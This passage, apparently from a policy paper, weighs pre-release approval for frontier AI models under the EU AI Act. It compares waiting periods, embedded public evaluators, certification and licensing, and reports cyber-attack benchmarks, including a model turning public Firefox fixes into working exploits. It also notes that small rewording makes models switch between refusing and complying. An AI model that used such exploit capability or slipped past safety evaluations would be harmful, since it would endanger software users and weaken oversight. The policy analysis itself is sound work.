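The gap also varies by ability. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a test of exploiting them, GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5 (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). In a six-hour test, Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-development tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130. So by August, restricting Mythos 5 no longer kept the ability to find vulnerabilities scarce,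 but it still denied most attackers a much stronger ability to exploit them.

Price also matters. AISI calculated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

### When a gradual release gives supervisors time

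A company can release a model to a few partners first and to everyone else later. In theory, this gives the AI Office time to examine the model before most people can use it, which the Act does not provide. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Z.ai began with a similar arrangement for GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes as access for selected security partners in controlled environments.

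Officials may receive a signatory's Model Report during this period, perhaps weeks before the general release. The report is due when the company places the model on the market. Under the Act, supplying it to even one partner in the EU as part of its business probably counts. If all the early partners are outside the EU, however, officials get the report only when the model reaches Europe. ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5 suggests that European authorities can't count on being among the first to get a new model.

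The length of the period matters too. Axios reported Z.ai's restrictions on 14 August, and Epoch AI was describing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by 16 October, nine weeks later. If Z.ai had published the weights by then, a prepared team could have tested the model for one risk, but a full evaluation on the contested calendar, which takes 12 weeks, would have come too late. The Office could finish testing a hosted model after its general release and still have the safeguards improved, but for an open-weight model the tests and any improvements have to be finished before the weights are published.

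Vetted partners also use a model differently from criminals. A few dozen security firms may report useful results for months without trying to deceive the model, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence that the model is hard to misuse. To test for misuse, the company or the Office would need people to attack the safeguards during the trial.

In cybersecurity, the best reason to restrict a model is that defenders can fix software before attackers have the same tool. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3, eWeek reports. But a fix helps only once it reaches users. In October, researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet included in an update. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Software makers therefore have to deliver fixes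 to users faster, because attackers can use a public fix to find the flaw it repairs.

A rival's release can end the benefit early. If another company hosts an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers will use that one, but the Commission can at least try to have the rival's safeguards improved too. It can't do that once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it appeared in June, to be significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature when it argued that month that open-weight models had already caught up.

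Uren is right that such restrictions are useful only for a limited time. Whenever a strong open-weight model appears, the Office should check whether restricting a hosted model still protects anyone. The restriction is worth keeping if the hosted model is still much better at turning vulnerabilities into attacks. If the open-weight model is equally good at this, the restriction mainly inconveniences defenders, and the Office should lift it.

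A delay of about half a year is less useful against biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. The estimates for cyber ability also don't measure how far open-weight models trail in biology. If a model could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, the most important decision is whether to publish its weights at all, which the Act leaves to the provider alone.

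## Adding an approval step: designs, benefits and costs

If a company plans to publish the weights of a dangerous model, an authority can prevent the harm only by acting before release. The Act gives the AI Office no regular opportunity to do so. The EU could create one with a change as small as asking for documents earlier or as large as requiring a licence.

| Design | Who decides on release | Evidence | Time | If the authority does not respond | Does the Act need amending? |
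|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Model Report | The company | The company's own report | For example, 20 business days before release | The company releases the model | No, for companies that sign the Code |
| Waiting period | The company, unless the authority intervenes | The report and any tests the authority runs | Fixed, for example 60 days | The company releases the model when the period ends | Yes |
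| Public evaluators inside the company | The company, unless the evaluators order a stop | Direct observation and tests | Continuous | Work continues | Yes |
| Certification | An outside auditor | Tests against a published standard | Agreed with the auditor | Release depends on the auditor's certificate | Yes |
| Licence | A public authority | The company's file and the authority's tests | Set by law, often with pauses | The company has to wait | Yes |

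The Act can be amended in less than a year. The Commission proposed the last amendment in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026. But that amendment postponed duties, and one that added duties would probably meet more resistance.

### Earlier reports and waiting periods

The smallest change would be an earlier deadline for the Model Report. A revised Code could require the full report, including the test results, 20 business days before release instead of up to 15 business days after it. A company that finished its tests on 26 February 2027 would then release its model around the end of March instead of on 1 March. The AI Office would gain time to read the report but no new powers. If it found a serious problem, it would still have to rely on a request for information or a legally uncertain interim measure.

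The Office could get some of this benefit today by requesting test results under Article 91 soon after a company notifies it of a new model. But the company might object that its duties do not begin until release, so a deadline in the Act would be more reliable. Such a deadline would also bind companies that have not signed the Code.

A waiting period goes further because the company cannot release the model until the period ends. The EU already has such a rule for large mergers. The companies must notify the Commission and wait, and the Commission normally has 25 working days for its first review. If it does not decide in time, the merger can go ahead.

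In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a similar rule for the United States. Khan (2026) reproduces the proposal and examines it clause by clause in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security + Technology. The proposal would require CAISI, the American testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

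Khan objects that such a rule is weakest when the agency is most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would be sensible for the EU too. A single 30-day extension, for example, would give the Office more time to finish its work, and a company would still know the longest it might have to wait before releasing its model.

Waiting periods can also apply to a company's internal use of a model, rather than its public release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. To adopt such a rule, the EU would have to settle whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

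### Public evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Hungary published an informal discussion paper that proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to Bede (2026), these experts could join during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop the development of models they considered risky. Hungary's minister for science and technology, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea on 1 December before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He pointed to similar proposals in Amodei's essay, but argued that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough.

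This design would give officials better evidence than any other, because the team would see failed tests and internal warnings as they occurred. It could raise a concern months before release, when the company can still retrain the model cheaply. But development would continue unless the team objected, so an understaffed team, like an understaffed office, would let models through.

A law would have to settle who on the team may order a stop, by what standard, and how the company can appeal. It would also need rules on conflicts of interest. Khan considers it almost unavoidable that people will move back and forth between companies and government evaluation teams, because hardly anyone outside the frontier companies has the necessary skills. Evaluators would therefore need to stay out of cases that involve a former employer.

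Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. Unlike those evaluators, Hungary's team would answer to a public authority and could halt development. Article 92 allows evaluations of a particular model but not a permanent presence or a power to halt development, so the EU would have to amend the Act to allow this.

### Certification by outside auditors

Certification would work much as it does for pacemakers, with an accredited auditor testing the model against a published standard. Setting that standard is the hard part. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that no major AI law or framework defines acceptable risk in numbers. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation. They propose a similar approach for AI, in which an authority sets a maximum failure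 rate and the conditions under which it applies, and testers use statistics to check whether a system stays below it.

This method suits the automatic braking system that Levy and Perl use as their example better than it suits a frontier model. It measures accidental errors and does not cover deliberate attacks, although misuse is one of the main dangers of frontier models. Even for accidents, the number of tests is daunting. If testers observe no failures at all, the number of trials they need to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* is roughly:

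n ≈ 3 / p

To certify that an agent causes a serious incident in fewer than one task in 200,000, an auditor would need about 600,000 tasks without an incident. The tasks would also have to resemble real use, which is difficult when customers keep finding new uses.

Qualified auditors are scarce as well, and the company being certified would normally pay them. Khan notes that governments rely on private assessors when there are too many products for officials to handle. Khan counts only about five frontier developers in the United States, so public testers could be quicker to organise and more independent. The same reasoning applies in Europe, so as long as few companies develop frontier models, the EU would do better to expand the AI Office's own testing team than to rely on private auditors.

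### A licence

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) is an early proposal by Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They considered requiring licences to release frontier models, and possibly to develop them, but thought this could be excessive for the models of the time. In 2024 CAIP, an American advocacy group, drafted model legislation with permits, emergency powers and a new federal agency. *RTFB*, by thezvi, examines the draft.

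Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The bill has not become law.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that government have the power to "block or deter" dangerous releases. The proposed rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The EU's threshold has no revenue or spending condition, so a European licence based on it could cover a start-up that the proposed American rules would exempt. In the full version of its framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests that a threshold based on models'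 abilities may become necessary, because training a dangerous model may come to require less computation.

China already has a system that comes close to licensing. According to Levy and Perl, its 2023 rules require security assessments for generative AI services that can influence public opinion, and demand adherence to "core socialist values". Formally, the company files information with the authorities, but in practice it cannot open such a service to the Chinese public until the Cyberspace Administration of China has registered it. A 2024 standard requires the company to assemble at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model answers at least 90% of a sample acceptably.

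The Cyberspace Administration of China registered 238 AI services in 2024. It could handle so many because most of the tests concern the content of a chatbot's answers, which is much easier to check than an agent's ability to attack a power station. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. The system shows that a government can make companies wait for permission, but it is little help in estimating how long a serious test for catastrophic risks would take.

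EU medicines law gives a better idea of the time a thorough review needs. Under the rules in force in 2020, the European Medicines Agency had up to 210 days to assess a new medicine, not counting the time the company took to answer questions. For the Covid-19 vaccine from BioNTech and Pfizer, the agency began reviewing data on 6 October 2020, while trials were still under way. The formal application followed on 1 December, and the Commission authorised the vaccine on 21 December, 20 days after the application and 76 days after the review began. An authority for AI models could save time in the same way if companies sent it their test results during development.

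Companies would also need to know the approval criteria in advance. The US government, which had earlier put fast innovation first, began expanding its tests of unreleased models in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But the White House reportedly planned to show its rules for vetting models only to a select group of companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Critics warned that this secrecy could give some developers a head start (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). Secret criteria would be more harmful under a licence, because a company that did not know them could have its release delayed by months.

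### The case for approval

The argument for approval before release rests on five premises:

1. Frontier models could cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. Supervision after release comes too late to prevent this harm.
3. An authority could detect the danger before release.
4. The delay costs less than the harm it avoids.
5. A European rule would also affect releases elsewhere.

The premise about releases elsewhere matters mainly for harm that crosses borders. If any of the other premises is false, the drawbacks of requiring approval probably outweigh the benefits.

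### Harm that nobody can undo

Nobody can reverse deaths from an engineered pathogen or recall a model's weights once they are public. A sceptic can reply that AI has not yet caused such a catastrophe. Ordinary security practice could have prevented nearly all the damage from the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. It seems unfair to delay hundreds of useful products because of a disaster that may never happen.

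This objection is a good reason to limit approval to the few models that could plausibly cause such harm. But it does not refute the premise, because a government that acts only after a catastrophe has to accept at least one. Two bodies that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, made a similar distinction on 16 November 2026. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they accept that lower-risk applications may progress faster, but want stronger testing and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

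### Whether the threat of later sanctions is enough

The threat of a sanction after an accident can prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made this argument in September 2026 against calls to slow AI development, saying that labs face significant liability if their models cause harm (The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026)).

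*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares holding companies liable for harm with regulating them in advance. Liability has the advantage that companies usually know more about their own risks than an authority does. It also saves money, because courts only need to act when harm has occurred. Regulation in advance has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or might escape a lawsuit, for example because nobody can trace the harm to its product.

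For catastrophic risks, the inability to pay is the main problem. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing €1 trillion of damage, and its developer has assets of €300 billion:

- The expected damage is €1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = €1 billion.
- The most the developer can expect to lose is €300 billion ÷ 1,000 = €300 million.
- A fine at the €9 billion ceiling for a company with €300 billion of turnover has an expected cost of only €9 million.

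Removing the risk would be worth up to €1 billion, but a developer that considers only its own losses would spend at most €300 million. If it expected a fine but no damages claims, it would spend at most €9 million. A developer may care about more than money, and an early withdrawal could cost it more than a fine. But Zuckerberg's argument is weakest for the largest disasters, where prevention matters most.

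Liability can also fail if a company does not know how much care a court will expect. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson found that this uncertainty can make companies take too little or too much care, and that a minimum standard set in advance can correct the shortfall. When the law uses both liability and regulation, the minimum standard should be lower than it would be under regulation alone.

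An approval step could therefore be limited to checking that a company has run certain tests and installed certain safeguards, leaving finer judgements to later supervision. For many risks of hosted models, action after release can still come in time, because the provider can repair or switch off the model quickly. It would come too late for published weights and for any ability that someone could use to cause mass deaths within weeks of release.

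### Whether an authority would notice the danger

An authority that approves releases needs to recognise a dangerous model, but the company knows its model better than any official does. In Shavell's theory, this difference in knowledge is a reason to prefer liability. Tests narrow the gap but can mislead. Levy and Perl cite research in which slight changes to the wording of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying in 5% to 20% of cases. A model that passes an official test could therefore fail it if only the punctuation changed.

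More experts would not fully solve the problem. Martino Lena argues that outside experts still judge a model by standards the company has set, and that better science alone cannot settle what counts as harmful or as a good evaluation. An authority would have to make those judgements itself and defend them in court.

Governments know some things that companies do not. OpenAI's proposal mentions classified intelligence and expertise in biological and other weapons. An official who knows where terrorists usually fail when making a pathogen can design a better test than a company that has to guess. But Khan warns that even American agencies lack workable arrangements for sharing such information with model testers. Sharing it would be harder still in Europe, where the member states rather than the Commission run the intelligence services.

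The premise is most plausible for cyber and biological abilities, which testers can measure at least roughly. It is much weaker for loss of control, which Khan finds no accepted way to measure. Approval on that point could do harm if customers took it as proof that a model was safe. An authority could avoid this by stating which risks it had tested and leaving the company fully responsible for the rest.

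An authority that caught only half of the dangerous models before release could still prevent a great deal of harm. Whether that would justify the delay depends on how the harm prevented compares with the harm the delay would cause.

### What a delay costs

During a review, users still have the previous model, so the cost is the value of the improvement they have to wait for. Suppose a new model is worth €3 billion a year more to Europeans than the old one. A 60-day delay then costs:

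€3 billion × 60/365 ≈ €0.5 billion

Suppose also that a dangerous model would cause €500 billion of damage, and that the review would catch half of such models. The review pays for itself if more than one model in 500 would otherwise cause this damage:

€500 billion × 1/500 × 1/2 = €0.5 billion

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true probability. It is probably far below one in 500 for a small update to a hosted model. For the first open-weight model that could help a novice produce a pathogen, it could well be higher than one in 500, and the damage could exceed €500 billion.

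The calculation also leaves out safety benefits that a delay postpones. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about six to seven months in cyber ability. If European security firms had to wait 60 days for a new closed model, they would lose almost a third of the time they have to find and repair weaknesses before open-weight models catch up. The authority could reduce this loss by letting vetted defenders use the model during the review.

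A complicated procedure may also discourage companies from applying at all. An article in Notice & Comment makes this point about housing developers, who may build on a less promising site elsewhere if one city's approvals are slow and unpredictable. A frontier developer would not give up the whole European market because of a 60-day wait, but it might skip Europe for a minor model or release it there last. A fixed deadline would help, because companies can plan around a known delay more easily than an open-ended one.

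### Releases outside Europe

A company can obey a European delay by releasing its model everywhere else first. Google did something similar with its chatbot Bard, which it opened to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after the Irish data protection authority had raised concerns.

This objection is serious for cyberattacks and pathogens. A criminal outside Europe could use the model to attack a hospital in Brussels while European officials were still testing the model. If the company published the weights abroad, the European review would be pointless, because anyone in the EU could download them.

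The United States has more power over American developers than the EU does, as Anthropic's worldwide suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed. According to Bove (2026), the US government restored access after working with the company to ensure what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "alignment" with US interests. A European order would be much easier to confine to Europe, because blocking a region is easier than checking every user's nationality.

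A European approval step would still have some influence on releases elsewhere. A company would find it awkward to sell a model in New York that European officials had just rejected because it could help make biological weapons. Other governments could read the officials' findings and act on them. A company that wanted a single worldwide release date might wait for European approval, but it would have less reason to do so if its rivals did not wait.

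An agreement between governments would be more dependable. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes an earlier proposal by Amodei for a deal with China requiring tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. If the United States, China and the EU accepted the same minimum tests, companies would gain little by choosing where to release first. Without such an agreement, a European approval step would protect Europeans mainly from risks that depend on access to the model in Europe, such as manipulation by a widely used chatbot. Many of those risks are the easiest to correct after release.

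### The queue for a 60-day review

A large developer makes one main release about every 56 days, or 6.5 a year. If it could work on its next model during a 60-day review, it would still release one every 56 days, but each would arrive 60 days later. If it had to wait for each decision before starting final work on the next model, the interval would grow to 116 days, or about three releases a year.

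The review would last slightly longer than the interval between releases, so each large developer would have one model under review on average. The average number under review is the number of applications per day multiplied by the length of a review in days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together make about 20 main releases a year:

20/365 × 60 ≈ 3.3 models under review

Suppose five other providers each release four models a year, which brings the total to 40. Suppose also that a full review takes 80 weeks of work: 64 for testing the four compulsory risks, as in the earlier staffing estimate, and 16 for reading the file and preparing the decision. If one person works 44 weeks a year, the staff requirements are as follows:

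| Which models get a full review | Full reviews a year | Average number of models under review | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All main releases of the three large developers | 20 | 3.3 | 36 |
| All main releases of eight providers | 40 | 6.6 | 73 |
| One new generation a year from each of eight providers, with a 10-day check for the other 32 releases | 8 | 2.2 | 20 |

The last row assumes that a short check takes eight weeks of work. None of the figures includes managers, lawyers for court cases or the staff who supervise models after release.

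If the AI Office's roughly 40 staff who enforce the rules on models did nothing but reviews, they could complete 22 a year. If they received 40 applications in the first year, 18 would still be waiting at the end of it, and a company applying then would wait about ten months for its review to begin. A licence requirement would keep those 18 models off sale until their reviews were complete, whereas a rule like OpenAI's would let companies release them without a completed review.

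An average also understates the workload in busy periods. If Google and OpenAI had applied for approval on the dates of their main releases between 13 October and 18 November 2026, four models would have been under review at once.

Hiring enough reviewers may be harder than funding them. Khan estimates that a draft American bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects the main constraint to be a shortage of experts, whom companies can pay more, rather than computing power. The difference between 73 reviewers and 20 is therefore important.

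The EU should therefore reserve the full review for new generations and for models whose weights a company wants to publish. OpenAI's proposal also calls for clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation. The threshold should depend on test results and changes to safeguards, since a company could otherwise avoid review by presenting a large advance as an update. The authority would also have to check some of those test results itself, which is another reason to require the results before release.

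### Positions in late 2026

The companies disagree about how much power a government should have. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI says it wants frontier safety to focus on preventing harm rather than relying mainly on accountability afterwards, but its proposal gives the evaluator no veto. Anthropic would let the government block a release. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have opposed calls to slow development.

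Amodei opposes a general pause and presents a legal framework as a way to slow down enough to stay safe. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that these proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Large developers have a stake in the details, because they can afford a 60-day wait more easily than a start-up with one product and little cash.

Companies also want a say in the tests. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour industry practices developed alongside government oversight. Anthropic can consistently support both industry-led practices and a government veto, but a veto is a weak check if the companies write the test. Khan proposes taking technical advice from companies but publishing the methods, having others check them and leaving the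 final wording to the public body.

The European civil society groups behind November's open letter have focused on making the existing law work. They demand that the EU be able to verify what companies declare, an ability an authority would also need before it could approve models.

The Commission has defended the existing law and sought cooperation with companies. In September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace development. She also called for international cooperation on testing.

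The European Group on Ethics and the Chief Scientific Advisors likewise put effective enforcement of the Act first. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop it. Their abstract does not mention a licence. Hungary's proposal goes further than any of these European positions because it would let public experts stop a model during its development.
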